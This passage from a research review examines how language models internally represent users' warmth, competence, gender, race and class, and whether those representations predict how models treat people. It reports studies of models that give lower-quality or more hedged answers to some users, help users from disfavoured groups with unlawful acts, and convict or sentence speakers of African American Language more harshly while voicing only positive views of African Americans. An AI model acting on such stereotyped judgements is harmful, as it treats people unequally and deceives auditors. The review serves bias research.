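For each message, Deas and McKeown recorded the output of every layer's multilayer perceptron, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For each layer and dimension, they trained a probe on four fifths of the messages and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been the test set. Accuracy rose quickly through the early layers, peaked at or before the middle of the model and then slowly declined. At their peak, the probes classified 80 to 90% of messages correctly for warmth and 75 to 85% for competence, making them more accurate than the models' third-person answers. Probes on other kinds of activations gave similar results.

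Deas and McKeown compare the advantage for warmth with people's tendency to give warmth more weight than competence when forming impressions. A simpler explanation is that text reveals warmth more clearly. The human readers also recognised the intended warmth more often than the intended competence, and sentences written by people show the same difference. For *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), four to seven people rated how each of more than 1,600 social media posts portrays a person or group. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 for trust, 0.50 for sociability and 0.30 for competence.

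A baseline that only counted words supports the same conclusion. It scored nearly 20 points higher on warmth than on competence, so individual words reveal much of the warmth in these messages. Warm messages contained more greetings and words such as "wondering" and "could", and cold ones more "why", "just" and "even". Wu and colleagues found a related asymmetry in a larger Llama model, where the warmth probes responded more to descriptive words and the competence probes more to group names.

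The probes outperformed word counts by more for competence than for warmth. This is only weak evidence that the models compute something about competence beyond the wording, because the baseline discarded useful cues to competence. Deas and McKeown converted the text to lower case and deleted all punctuation before counting words, which removed some of the clearest differences between a polished message and a careless one. A classifier that also counts short sequences of letters, like Garg's, would catch more misspellings and be a fairer baseline.

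Message length was another cue. Messages from users with favourable traits were on average 16 to 31% longer than messages from users with unfavourable traits, depending on the model and the dimension.

### What else the probes could be detecting

A probe trained on two labels can detect only those two, so the high accuracies show that warmth and competence are readable from the activations, but not that they are prominent there. Deas and McKeown used dictionaries that also contain words for religion, politics and status, but left those words out. Messages written to fit them could be used to compare those dimensions with warmth and competence.

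The existing messages could help show whether the model represents users along two dimensions or four. The dictionaries label each warmth word as sociability or morality, and each competence word as ability or agency, so researchers could train a separate probe for each of the four. If a probe trained on "honest" and "dishonest" users classified friendly and unfriendly users just as well, the model would probably have a single warmth dimension.

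The design deals better with the possibility that both probes merely detect valence. Because every warmth trait appears with every competence trait, about half of the messages describe users who are good in one respect and bad in the other. Suppose a model placed users on a single line from bad to good, with warmth counting for more than competence. From best to worst, the order would be:

1. warm and competent
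2. warm and incompetent
3. cold and competent
4. cold and incompetent

A cut in the middle of this line would sort users perfectly by warmth, but no single cut could sort them by competence with more than 75% accuracy, because the second and third kinds of user are in the wrong order. The best competence probes reached 75 to 85%, even though some messages fit their labels poorly, so a single line from bad to good is unlikely to explain these results.

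Real users' messages also suggest that the warmth and competence readings reflect more than valence. If they reflected valence alone, they would be positively correlated, but across 2,000 messages they had weak negative correlations, from −0.12 to −0.27 depending on the model. The correlations may be negative partly because casual language can seem both friendly and unprofessional.

It is less clear that each probe learned one general dimension. Every warmth trait appears in 2,090 messages, so a probe tested on "hospitable" users had usually trained on more than 1,600 other messages by "hospitable" users. It could have learned to recognize 131 ways of writing without learning what the warm ones have in common. Deas and McKeown also print the same two long messages, word for word, as examples from both Llama models. Unless that is a printing error, the messages were formulaic enough for near-copies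 to end up in both the training and the test data. Testing each probe only on traits absent from its training data would show whether it learned a general dimension.

Deas and McKeown had each model write its own messages because different observers form different impressions of the same person. However, the probe may then detect the model's idea of how a cold person writes, and real cold people may write differently. In the human check, readers shared the model's idea, but they saw only messages written by models.

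In Garg's results, the wording-only classifier's accuracy for age, gender and socioeconomic status fell from over 90% to between 76 and 90% when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama 2. The classifier had relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations. Deas and McKeown have messages from three models, so they could run a similar test by training a probe on one model's messages and testing it on another's, with the same model processing both. A failure to transfer would not be unusual, since probes trained on explicit user cues failed on natural conversations in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*.

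The probes may also measure the message rather than the person who sent it. If a polite user pastes in an insulting letter and asks how to answer it, the warmth score should drop only if the probe is measuring the text instead of the user. The training messages can't separate the two because each contains only the user's own words.

### Quality and hedging in answers to real prompts

Deas and McKeown tested whether the readings relate to what a model does, using a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. They sampled the opening messages of 2,000 English conversations, leaving out code, tables and anything shorter than 10 words or longer than 100. For each message, the probes gave one probability that the user was warm and another that the user was competent. The three models answered the messages, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rated each answer's quality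 from 1 to 9.

Deas and McKeown also counted hedging words in the answers. Their list included "weasel words", which make vague claims, and "peacock words", which exaggerate, so the count covers more than expressions of doubt. They used regressions to relate quality and hedging to the two readings, controlling for prompt and answer length. The table converts their coefficients into the effect of moving one reading from 0 to 1.

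| Model | Warmth: odds of a higher quality rating | Competence: odds of a higher quality rating | Warmth: expected hedging words | Competence: expected hedging words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | × 2.9 | × 2.5 | × 0.63 | × 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | × 1.6 | × 1.5 | × 0.87 (not significant) | × 0.31 |
| OLMo 2 7B | × 2.1 | × 1.4 | × 1.49 | × 0.50 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, moving the competence reading from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of a higher quality rating by about 1.5. If half of the answers to users with a reading of 0 scored at least 8, about 60% of the answers to users with a reading of 1 would. The same change cuts the expected number of hedging words to about 31% of the number at a reading of 0.

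These figures compare the two ends of the scale, and simple averages differ much less. When Deas and McKeown split the prompts by whether the probe classed the user as competent, Llama 3.1 8B's answers averaged 7.78 for competent users and 7.70 for incompetent ones. They contained an average of 0.62 and 0.72 hedging words, a difference of about one word in every ten answers. Neither difference was statistically significant. Average hedging did not differ significantly by competence in the other two models either, although the regressions found a significant effect in all three.

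The quality results are weak evidence that warmth and competence matter separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, the coefficients were 0.49 for warmth and 0.39 for competence, so a single score for overall favourability would have predicted quality almost as well. The hedging results are better evidence, because the coefficient was −1.18 for competence but only −0.14 for warmth, and in OLMo the two had opposite signs. The hiring experiments that Gallo and colleagues collected did not find such a separate effect in people.

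Another weakness is that the user's style may bias the quality ratings. The judge was a Llama model, like two of the three models it assessed, and a model that answers differently depending on a user's style might also judge answers differently because of it. Human ratings would help, as would giving the judge a neutral rewording of each prompt.

Some differences in quality may also be justified. A vague request is hard to answer well, whoever sends it, and the regressions controlled for a prompt's length but not its clarity. A beginner may also need a different answer from an expert, and Deas and McKeown accept that adapting to a user's knowledge can be desirable, for instance in teaching. The regressions can't distinguish these differences from stereotyped treatment.

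Hedging may similarly depend on the topic. Prompts with low competence readings contained more pronouns and more words about social life, and questions about people often deserve more cautious answers than technical ones. These prompts also contained more words that refer to women, most clearly in OLMo, though their writers were not necessarily women. This could reflect a gender stereotype, but it could also reflect the kinds of request that mention women, such as stories or personal problems.

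Deas and McKeown did not change any activations, so their regressions can't show that a low competence reading causes hedging. The wording of a prompt might separately affect both the reading and the hedging. Steering the competence reading while leaving the prompt unchanged would test whether the reading has a causal effect.

### African American Language

Deas and McKeown also applied the probes to African American Language, a variety of English associated with most, but not only, African Americans. They compared 200 tweets in this variety with 200 in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety that follows the norms of white Americans. Llama 3.1 8B's probes gave both sets low scores for warmth and competence, perhaps because tweets differ so much from the requests in the training data. The tweets in African American Language scored lower on both. The more strongly a separate classifier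 associated a tweet with African American Language, the lower its scores for competence (a correlation of −0.52) and warmth (−0.32).

Because tweets by different people also differ in topic and mood, Deas and McKeown used a second dataset, which pairs each text in African American Language with a text in White Mainstream English that has the same content. The texts in African American Language again received lower readings. The t-statistic, which measures how clearly a difference stands out from random variation rather than how large it is, was −24.78 for competence and −3.89 for warmth.

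The result for warmth may be weaker than it looks. Deas and McKeown calculated the statistics across five versions of each probe, trained on largely the same data. If they counted every pair of texts five times, this could have inflated the statistics by a factor of up to √5 (about 2.2). Dividing by that factor leaves −11.1 for competence, which is still highly significant, but only −1.7 for warmth, which would no longer be statistically significant.

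The paired texts have the same content, so the lower competence readings can't come from differences in topic, but they might come from informality. The messages that models wrote for incompetent users contained more casual forms such as "gonna" and "aight", some of which overlap with features of African American Language. If the probe learned to treat casual spelling as a sign of incompetence, it would give the African American Language texts low scores even if the model did not associate them with Black speakers. A third version of each text, in equally casual White Mainstream English, would separate the two explanations.

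Either explanation would mean harm for people who write this way, but the remedies would differ. Removing information about race from the activations might not affect a link between casual spelling and incompetence. The result may also not extend to Black users who write in standard English. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues to the same group membership change a model's behaviour in different ways, and that dialect was the most divergent cue. It suggests that such cues carry several signals at once.

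Deas and McKeown warn that lower competence readings could lead to worse answers for speakers of African American Language. They base this on two separate experiments, one that measured readings on the dialect texts and another that measured the quality of answers to the 2,000 real prompts. They did not measure the quality of answers to the dialect texts.

### Human-labelled sentences as an independent check

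The posts that Ayesh and colleagues collected could help with several of these problems because people wrote them and other people rated them. The dataset contains 1,633 post-target pairs, with targets such as Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, women and religious people. Raters scored each pair from −3 to 3 for trust, sociability and competence. A probe that performed well on these posts could not be relying on writing patterns specific to the model that generated its training messages.

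However, the ratings describe how the author portrays the target, while Deas and McKeown's probes are supposed to measure the author. For example, one post compares Trump's presidential dreams to unicorns, and the raters scored Trump, not the author, −3 for competence. Using the ratings directly as the correct answers for a user probe would therefore be a mistake.

Researchers could use this mismatch as a test by asking people to rate the writers of the same posts, then checking whether the competence probe follows those ratings or the ratings of the target. If it followed the target's ratings, it would be responding to talk of ability or weakness anywhere in the text rather than to the writer. Warmth would be less useful for this test because a hostile post tends to make both its writer and its target look cold.

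Researchers can also use the dataset to separate the dimensions from valence. Among posts that already had sentiment labels, the positivity of the language correlated with ratings of trust (0.72), sociability (0.73) and competence (0.61), so a probe that detected only positive language would look fairly successful. But in 159 pairs, the ratings for different dimensions had opposite signs. For example, a post calling Clinton "lying" and "conniving" was rated −3 for trust and sociability but +1 for competence. To get such cases right, a probe trained to read how a post portrays its target would have to distinguish competence from general approval.

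Nearly 63% of the pairs in the dataset concern Clinton or Trump, so a probe might learn political opinions instead of general dimensions. Ayesh and colleagues define competence to include power and dominance, and their guidelines give "hitman" as a word associated with high competence. Deas and McKeown's competence words cover agency as well as ability, but a reader can learn little about a writer's power from a request for help with a laptop. Agreement on competence is as low as 0.30, so researchers would also need more ratings per post before they could treat a weak match as a failure of the probe.

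## What models encode about users when nobody looks for warmth or competence

Several research groups have looked for how models represent user attributes other than warmth and competence, such as gender, income or the purpose behind a request. If warmth and competence summarise how a model represents people, its representations of these attributes should be mostly combinations of the two.

### Age, gender, education and class

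In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots. They had introduced the approach in 2024, along with a prototype dashboard for showing people what a chatbot had inferred about them. Few real conversations come with facts about the user, so they had ChatGPT and a Llama model play different kinds of users. They then trained a linear probe for each attribute on the chatbots' activations. Garg later criticised these probes after finding that the wording of the invented conversations revealed the attributes.

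The 2025 paper also tests the gender probe, without retraining, on Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. The probe was right 89.5% of the time, so it learned more than how ChatGPT imitates men and women. But a classifier that only counts words might also do well on these comments, and the figure would be less impressive if most of the writers were men.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots use these representations. They shifted the activations along a probe's direction while a chatbot answered 120 requests, and the answers changed in the same way as when the user stated the attribute outright. When they gradually raised the representation of socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested also changed gradually.

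A direction named after a group may encode a stereotype of the group instead of membership in it. Chen and colleagues first included non-binary users, then dropped the category because non-binary gender was conflated with sexual orientation in both the invented conversations and the resulting classifiers.

If models share human stereotypes, the direction for socioeconomic status should lie close to the one for competence, and the direction for age should point towards warmth and away from competence. Gender is harder to predict, since a model could associate women with warmth and still encode much about gender that is unrelated to warmth.

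### What names, jobs and hobbies reveal

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes on 2,500 invented messages in which users stated their gender, race and class. They applied the same probes to messages that mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby. For Magistral, a French model with 24 billion parameters, the gender probe scored the typically female first name as more female than the typically male one in about 99% of pairs. The race probe did almost as well with surnames most common among Black or white Americans.

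For jobs, they compared the readings with American labour statistics on 50 occupations. The table shows rank correlations.

| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

A user who mentions being a nurse therefore shifts the model's representation towards "female" without saying anything about gender. The association probably comes from the training text. OLMo 2 1B, the fourth model in the study, has a public training corpus, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could count how often texts about each job described a woman. Those shares correlated at 0.80 with the model's gender readings for jobs, and the same comparison for sports gave 0.78.

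The readings also resemble human associations, though less closely for class. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as foods, vehicles and kinds of music, on scales for gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered pairs of items the same way people did about 80% of the time for gender and race, and 68% of the time for class. Guessing would give 50%. Agreement on class was 89% for vehicles but close to chance for clothes and music.

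These orderings give some reason to doubt that gender reduces to competence. On GPT-OSS's gender scale for occupations, bankers and plumbers ranked next to each other at the male end, although bankers have much higher status and so should seem more competent. Low warmth might explain the bankers' position, but it explains the food ordering less well. Users who liked beer or steak ranked as more male than those who liked salad, and salad eaters aren't obviously warmer or more competent.

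Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested career advice, using 200 pairs of jobs in which one is typically associated with men and the other with women. When users asked for advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose more than 98% of the time and asked for more context. It did choose when the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) included the user's sport as a remembered fact. If the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 picked the typically male job in 82.7% of cases.

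For sports associated with women, the paper reports 62.5% but describes this number in two ways, both of which imply that the sport changed the advice. The text presents it as the share of typically male jobs, which would make the difference between the two kinds of sport about 20 percentage points. The figure caption presents both sports' numbers as shares of stereotypical recommendations. GPT-5 would then have chosen the typically female job in 62.5% of these cases and the typically male job in 37.5%, making the difference between the two kinds of sport about 45 points.

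The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 inferred the user's gender and then acted on it. A boxer might suit a physical job whatever their gender, so a model could recommend the job based on the sport alone. Researchers could repeat the test on GPT-OSS while holding the model's representation of the user's gender fixed. If the sport then stopped affecting the advice, inferred gender would be the likely explanation.

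### Thirteen attributes and one shared line

The attributes described so far are mostly demographic. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds traits closer to what social psychologists study, such as the user's intent and emotional state. It covers 13 attributes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 3 7B.

The researchers first have the model answer multiple-choice questions about the user after each conversation, such as whether the user's intent is good-faith or abusive. They vary the wording and order of the options and average the probabilities, which they call the model's beliefs. These beliefs may be wrong about the user, and they depend somewhat on how the question is asked. On average, 72 to 78% of the versions of a question produced the most common answer.

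Next, the researchers compress the model's activations after the conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128. They expand this short vector back to full length and add it to the activations of a second copy of the model, which is given the questions but not the conversation. They train the compression until the second copy's answers resemble the first's. The vector must therefore contain the information the second copy needs to answer questions about the user.

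To find a direction for an attribute, Holmov and colleagues averaged the vectors of users on each side, such as benign and adversarial, and took the difference. Four of these directions were almost the same, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.91:

- from adversarial to benign intent;
- from sceptical of AI to trusting it;
- from low to high tolerance of the AI's errors;
- from a hostile to a conversational style.

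Benign intent is close to the definition of warmth, and a conversational style resembles friendliness. A model that links the two resembles people, whose ratings of others' morality and sociability also tend to rise together. Where a user falls on this combined dimension also affects whether the model refuses a request, so the model uses it for more than answering questionnaires.

Trust in AI and tolerance of errors match warmth less closely. A kind person may distrust chatbots, and an engineer who accepts no mistakes may mean no harm. The favourable ends of all four attributes describe someone who is easy for a chatbot to deal with, which is narrower than warmth. Those ends are also all pleasant, so the line could partly represent valence.

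A more mundane explanation is the makeup of the training data. About 31,000 of the roughly 58,000 texts were adversarial prompts from a safety research collection, and the rest were ordinary conversations. The two sources probably differ in many ways, including topic, length and tone. If most users whom the model classifies as hostile, sceptical or malicious come from the adversarial source, the direction for each attribute will mainly reflect the difference between the two sources.

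An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the average vectors of the two sources are 10 units apart. Adversarial prompts make up 80% of the users with hostile style and 10% of those with a conversational one, so the difference between sources contributes 0.7 × 10 = 7 units to the direction for style. Suppose the same shares apply to trust in AI. Each attribute also has 2 units of its own, at right angles to the other's and to the difference between sources. The directions are then (7, 2, 0) and (7, 0, 2), with a cosine similarity of

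49 / (49 + 4) ≈ 0.92

Style and trust would seem nearly identical even if they were unrelated within each source. Holmov and colleagues could check this by recalculating the four directions from the ordinary conversations alone. They could also test messages in which style and trust don't match, such as a polite request from a swindler or an angry complaint from someone with a harmless problem.

The overlap seems to make it harder to change one attribute at a time. When the researchers steered an attribute in Llama, the model's answers about that attribute flipped in 78% of cases, but its answers about the other 12 also flipped in 37% of cases on average. So a change that makes the model represent a user as more trusting might also change how it represents the user's other attributes.

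### No matching line for competence

Of the 13 attributes, education and the complexity of a user's reasoning are the closest to competence. If the model organised users by warmth and competence, these two should lie close to a second line, well apart from the first, but Holmov and colleagues report no such line.

That is weak evidence against one, because the researchers examined overlap only among the attributes they considered relevant to safety. Llama also classified 94% of users as university-educated, so its direction for education is based on relatively few contrasting cases. The researchers already have the vectors needed to compare all 13 attributes. The stereotype content model predicts high similarity between education and reasoning within ordinary conversations, and low similarity between either of them and intent.

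The three models arrange users in similar ways. Holmov and colleagues compared them using centred kernel alignment, which resembles the Mantel correlation but compares the similarities between users instead of traits. It averaged 0.75 across pairs of models, where 1 means the same arrangement, and 0.01 after random shuffling. The researchers also rotated one model's user vectors to fit another's space. When the two models had disagreed about a user, the second model's probe recovered the first model's belief from the rotated vector 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation.

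Shared geometry doesn't show how many dimensions matter. The measure depends mostly on the largest differences between users, so the three models may agree only because they all separate adversarial prompts from ordinary conversations. If agreement stayed high within ordinary conversations, that would be better evidence that the models represent people in a similar way.

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper, divided information about users into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, each with several subcategories. It found that each of the four kinds had its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent within the space of activations) with only a few dimensions. The four did not share one general direction for the user.

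Knowledge resembles competence and intent resembles warmth, but emotion and belief don't obviously fit either dimension. The researchers chose the four categories in advance, so the result doesn't show that a model represents users using exactly these four. The subspaces may also overlap. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space share at least a line, so intent and emotion could each have a plane and still share a line from pleasant to unpleasant. The finding is therefore compatible with the single line that Holmov and colleagues found among four closely related attributes.

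### Stated traits and natural conversation

Many of these probes were trained on self-descriptions that real users rarely give, such as "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor". Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such statements work on natural text. They added sentences such as "I don't have much money" to the start of ordinary requests, trained probes on the combined text, and compared them with probes trained on the model's beliefs about the users in their original collection.

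The scores below are macro-F1, an average that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.34.

| Training data | Score on stated traits | Score on natural text |
|---|---|---|
| Stated traits | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Natural text | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

Probes trained on stated traits were almost perfect on similar statements but little better than guessing on natural text. Holmov and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a stated trait differently from one it infers.

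The near-perfect scores may reflect how the researchers built the data. They wrote only four phrasings for each category and used them in both training and testing, changing only the request that followed. A probe could score well by recognising those sentences, and there would be no reason to expect it to work on other text. The correct answers also come from different sources, the user's own statement for stated traits and the model's answer to a question about the user for natural text.

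Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes transferred much better, from stated gender to names and jobs. Their test messages were also short and in the first person, and a name like Jamal or a job like nursing is a much stronger cue than a request for help with a budget. Perhaps a probe trained on explicit statements about the user works only when a message contains something nearly as explicit.

Even probes trained on real conversations predict demographics poorly. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used conversations whose writers had reported their own age, gender, education and other traits. The best macro-F1 was about 0.40 when the probes had to distinguish all the groups, and about 0.70 with two equally common groups. English proficiency was the easiest trait to predict, as expected, since it shows in the writing itself. Kimi K2.6, a much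 larger model, also did poorly when asked to guess the traits. It did better than always choosing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency.

The scores may be low because the conversations contained little information about the writers, not because the models failed to use it. A question about cafés, for example, rarely reveals the writer's age. Either way, high accuracy on invented conversations is a poor guide to what a model encodes about an ordinary user.

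The choice of cue also affects the models' answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways, including names, outright statements and earlier conversations. Across seven models, the average answers for a given group of users correlated strongly between cues. But the differences between groups changed with the cue, and outright statements produced stronger bias than subtler cues. Experiments in which users state their identity may therefore exaggerate the bias that most users encounter.

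Researchers can study subtler cues without training a probe by comparing matched conversations. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared conversations that differed only in details such as cultural references, foods or hobbies associated with a race, gender or age group. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They measured how far these details shifted the activations of five models and how much they changed the films the models recommended. In the conditions where the recommendations changed most consistently, larger shifts in activations accompanied larger changes in recommendations, with correlations mostly between 0.4 and 0.85.

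When a conversation contained cues to two attributes, such as race and gender, the activations moved largely by a combination of the movements that each cue caused alone. The films changed by 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. The pattern in the activations could mean that race and gender have separate directions, but it would also be possible if both cues affected only warmth and competence, because movements within a single plane add up too. Yan and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by testing whether the average movements for their nine groups fit into a plane.

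The movements also may not represent the user at all. If a user mentions a Kwanzaa celebration, a model might recommend films about Black families only because of the topic. Cues associated with white users did not significantly affect any of the five models' recommendations, perhaps because the models treat such users as the default.

### Emoji, grammar and price words

*What gives you away*, a study published on an online forum, edited 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel and cooking to make 520 pairs of messages that differ in a single feature. It applied probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues to Llama 3.2 3B.

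Adding an emoji affected the predicted gender more than any other edit did, changing it in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the predicted education level, and typing errors changed it in 8% of cases, nearly always downwards. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling had almost no effect on any of the predictions.

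The average effect of an emoji was smaller than its rank suggests. Probes of this kind add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. For a neutral message, the probe gave a 94% probability that the user was male, which is log-odds of about 2.75. An emoji lowered the log-odds by 0.62 on average, which would bring a neutral message to 2.13, or a probability of 89%, so the probe would still classify most such messages as male.

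Repeating the experiment on three other models produced a very similar pattern of effects, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original. But similar probes trained on similar conversations could share the same faults. For example, the probe rated a user who wrote "My husband and I" as more male than one who wrote "My wife and I", apparently because it responded to the gender of the word "husband". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used sentences about rich neighbours to try to prevent such errors.

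A reader on the forum suggested that the assumption that users are male might come from the probe rather than the model. In reply, the author asked the model for the user's gender after one neutral message, and it answered "male" 78% of the time, compared with 85% for the probe. In the models that Holmov and colleagues studied, the average user also read as male, European and middle-income. The assumption therefore seems to come partly from the models.

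These edits resemble the difference between the polished and misspelt requests for laptop help. Misspellings lowered the education reading here, and casual forms were common in the messages that models wrote for incompetent users in Deas and McKeown's study. The education and competence readings might reflect one judgement of ability, or two separate judgements that use the same cue. Emoji raise a similar question because they also changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 25% of pairs and of mood in 50%.

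### Whether the other attributes reduce to two dimensions

None of these studies measured warmth and competence, so any comparison with those dimensions is provisional. Intent is the attribute most likely to reduce to warmth, while knowledge, education and class probably overlap with competence. Gender and race are the least likely to reduce to either dimension, since the models connect them with foods, sports and music that have little to do with a person's kindness or ability. Warmth and competence probably capture part of a model's representation of a user but leave out much of its demographic content.

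Researchers could measure how much by finding all the directions in the same model. Let a be the cosine similarity between an attribute's direction and warmth, b its cosine similarity with competence, and ρ the cosine similarity between warmth and competence. The share of the attribute's direction that lies in the plane of warmth and competence is

(a² + b² − 2abρ) / (1 − ρ²)

If the gender direction had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with warmth and 0.3 with competence, and warmth and competence were at right angles, then 0.25 + 0.09 = 34% of its squared length would lie in the warmth-competence plane. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would average only 2/4,096, or 0.05%. The overlap would therefore be far too large to be chance, but about two thirds of the gender direction's squared length would lie outside the plane.

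The forum study's pairs of messages could provide a second test. Its probes and Deas and McKeown's warmth and competence probes both cover Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, so researchers could run all 520 pairs through both sets and try to predict each change in the gender reading from the changes in warmth and competence. If gender were only a combination of the two, the prediction would be nearly exact. If emoji moved the gender reading much further than predicted, the model would be encoding something about gender that warmth and competence don't capture.

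Both tests compare attributes that researchers already thought of. Lu and colleagues avoided this limitation by running a principal component analysis on roles. They needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70% of the variation, so two dimensions were not enough even for roles.

Nobody has yet published a similar analysis of users, but suitable data exist. One of the collections that Neplenbroek and colleagues used contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people, about five each. Researchers could subtract the average activation for each topic, average what remains over each person's conversations, and then calculate the principal components of the results. Separate groups of people could rate the same writers for warmth and competence. If those ratings matched the two largest components, and the remaining components had little effect on the model's answers,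 two scores would be a good summary of how the model represents its users.

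## Whether warmth and competence predict how models treat people

Warmth and competence scores could predict how a model treats a user even if they leave out much of what the model encodes about that user, as long as the treatment depends mainly on what the scores capture. Psychologists have already used warmth and competence to derive predictions about how people are treated, and researchers can compare those predictions with how chatbots treat users.

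### What the human theory forecasts

The BIAS map links warmth to active help or harm, and competence to passive help or harm. A chatbot can't physically attack people or avoid their company, so each kind of treatment needs an equivalent in conversation.

| How the model reads the user | Forecast for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Full answers without suspicion |
| Warm but not competent | Eager help that is oversimplified or patronising |
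| Competent but not warm | Thorough answers to routine requests, suspicion about ambiguous ones |
| Neither | Curt or careless answers |

Researchers have only partly tested these predictions. In Deas and McKeown's regressions, lower readings of either warmth or competence were associated with lower answer quality, which is relevant to the prediction of careless answers.

The prediction that models would be suspicious of cold users had less support in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked ten models for help with unlawful acts taken from Chinese and American court cases, and measured the warmth and competence that one model, DeepSeek-R1, attributed to users' groups in its written reasoning. Users from groups that seemed low in warmth or competence were more likely to get the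 unlawful help, whereas suspicion should have made the model help cold users less.

Wang and colleagues count this help as a harm because it exposes the users to legal trouble. On that view, the result looks more like careless service than trust. Low warmth and low competence had the same effect, so overall favourability might explain the result just as well.

Neither of these studies tested for patronising answers. To do that, researchers would have to hold the request and the user's actual knowledge constant and score how much each answer simplified or left out.

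### Regional stereotypes and choices between people

*Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* collected ratings and choices from six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model rated residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions on four warmth traits and four competence traits. Regions that a model rated warmer tended to get lower competence ratings, though this pattern was not significant in GPT-5.4.

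The models then did nine tasks in which they chose between two people who were identical except for their region. For example, they picked a student for an exchange programme or a person to trust with an important matter. Each region took part in 66 comparisons per task, and its score was the share it won.

The study does not correlate the ratings with the choices, but its appendix lists both for every region. For three of the models, those figures give the following correlations:

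| Model | Competence rating and choice for a high-prestige job | Competence rating and choice as trustworthy | Trustworthiness rating and choice as trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.88 | 0.65 | −0.12 |

Competence ratings predicted the job choices well, but the task was to choose which person was more likely to work in a job such as lawyer or physician. This is closer to another rating than to a decision about how to treat someone.

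The ratings of trustworthiness did not predict whom two of the three models would trust. Qwen rated people from Tibet 4.5 out of 5 for trustworthiness and people from Shanghai 4.0, yet it chose the person from Shanghai in 88% of their trust comparisons and the person from Tibet in only 22% of theirs. This may be partly because the ratings were coarse, since Qwen gave every region 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5. Using the average of all four warmth traits hardly improves the prediction. Competence alone accounts for 14% of the variation in Qwen's trust choices, and adding warmth raises this to 15%.

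Wealth might explain why competence was the better predictor. Averaged over the six models, a region's income per person correlated at 0.68 with its competence rating and at 0.72 with its score in social choices. The models may have favored people from richer regions and also rated them as more competent.

Some choices may not reflect any judgement of people. Chinese official statistics list the regions in a standard order that starts with Beijing. When the models choose a project partner, a region's position in the study's version of that list predicts their choices with a rank correlation of 0.96 for Qwen and 0.92 for DeepSeek. Wealth could account for some of this, since the list runs roughly from the richer east to the poorer west. But Hong Kong, near the end of the list, won only 9% of Qwen's comparisons despite a competence rating of 4.5. Politics may have played a part, or the model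 may have defaulted to a familiar order when nothing else favored either person.

Forced choices can also exaggerate a weak preference. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another won none. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate paired tweets with the same meaning in different dialects, separately and together, and found more bias when models saw the two tweets together. A chatbot usually answers one user at a time, so the separate ratings are closer to ordinary use.

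### Dialect and the gap between ratings and decisions

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American Language or standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. In one set, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, one in each dialect.

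The models matched speakers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In imagined trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American Language and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When sentencing a murderer, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for speakers of African American Language and 22.8% for speakers of standard English.

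When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the models associated them only with positive traits. But when given text in African American English that didn't mention race, the models associated the speaker only with negative traits, including "lazy" and "aggressive". An auditor who asked a model how warm and competent Black people are could therefore wrongly conclude that it would treat them well.

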